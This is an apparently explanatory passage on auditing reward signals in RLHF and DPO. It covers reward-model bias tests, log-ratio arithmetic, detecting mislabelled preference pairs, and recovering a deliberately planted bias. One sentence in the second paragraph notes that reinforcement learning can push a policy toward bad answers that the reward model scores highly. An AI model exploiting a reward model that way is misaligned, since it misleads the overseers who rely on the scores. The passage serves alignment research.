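The main advantage of an explicit reward model is that engineers can test it before they train a policy on it. They can change one fact in a response, or only its length, and see how the score changes. Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models by scoring every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to 54 questions about values. Models built on Llama tended to give higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about love and relationships, even when the models were trained on the same preference data. A team that finds such a bias can choose another base model or change the data before training the policy.

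In DPO the reward and the policy come from the same training run, so a team can inspect the reward only after the policy has learned from the data. But DPO runs take little enough compute that the team could inspect a trial model and start again. Testing an explicit reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy either, since reinforcement learning may lead the policy to bad answers that the reward model scores highly and the tests didn't cover.

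The log-ratio is not an advantage of DPO over RLHF, because RLHF also has a policy and a reference model from which to compute one. RLHF also has an independently trained reward model, so engineers can compare the log-ratio with its scores to see how closely the policy followed them. Suppose the reward model scores one response 0.3 higher than another. With $\beta = 0.1$, perfect optimisation would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by $e^3$, or about 20. If the odds have only doubled, training has fallen well short of its target.

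### Using implicit rewards in audits

Researchers have used implicit rewards to check preference data. If a trained policy's implicit reward is much higher for the response labelled as rejected, the label may be wrong. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) gives an example in which an explicit reward model had labelled a wrong answer as chosen and the correct one as rejected. The implicit rewards ranked the pair correctly, with −8.9 for the wrong answer and −3.4 for the correct one.

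Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched the HH-RLHF dataset of dialogue comparisons for contradictory labels and had Gemini 3.1 Pro confirm them. During DPO training, the implicit reward agreed with the label on 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of the confirmed errors.

Despite that large difference, disagreement with the implicit reward is a poor way to find wrong labels. If 5% of all labels were wrong and behaved like the confirmed errors, the implicit reward would disagree with about 30% of the labels in the dataset, and fewer than one in ten of those would be wrong. Song and colleagues instead found their candidates by measuring how showing the model a similar example changed the probability it gave to a label, which required no training. Repeating DPO after repairing or removing the flagged pairs raised preference accuracy by about half a percentage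 point.

Implicit and explicit rewards can also differ on which data are informative. *Less is More* (2025) found almost no correlation between the two rewards' margins on four datasets, although implicit margins from different models agreed closely. This could be because the models had learned the same real preferences, or because they shared a bias, such as one towards certain wording. The paper proposed combining both kinds of margin when selecting data.

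Auditing a model is harder than auditing a dataset, because the largest log-ratios often belong to responses that neither model would write. If a token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its log-ratio is 6.9. A rise from 20% to 60% gives 1.1 but matters far more to users. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each token's log-ratio by its average probability under the two models, which reduces the first score almost to zero and the second to 0.44.

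They tested this weighting by fine-tuning Gemma to favour ten words associated with authority, then checking which formula best recovered those words. The weighted score beat every alternative they tried. The test is sound because the researchers knew what they had changed. However, it covered only single words and used supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO, and the weighted score is no longer DPO's implicit reward.

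None of these studies tested whether implicit rewards help people understand a model. Researchers could test this directly by planting a known bias in the preference data, training a policy with DPO, and asking people to identify the bias or predict the policy's answers to new prompts. Some participants would see the token scores and others only sample answers. If the first group did no better, the scores would have added nothing to what people can learn from the model's answers.
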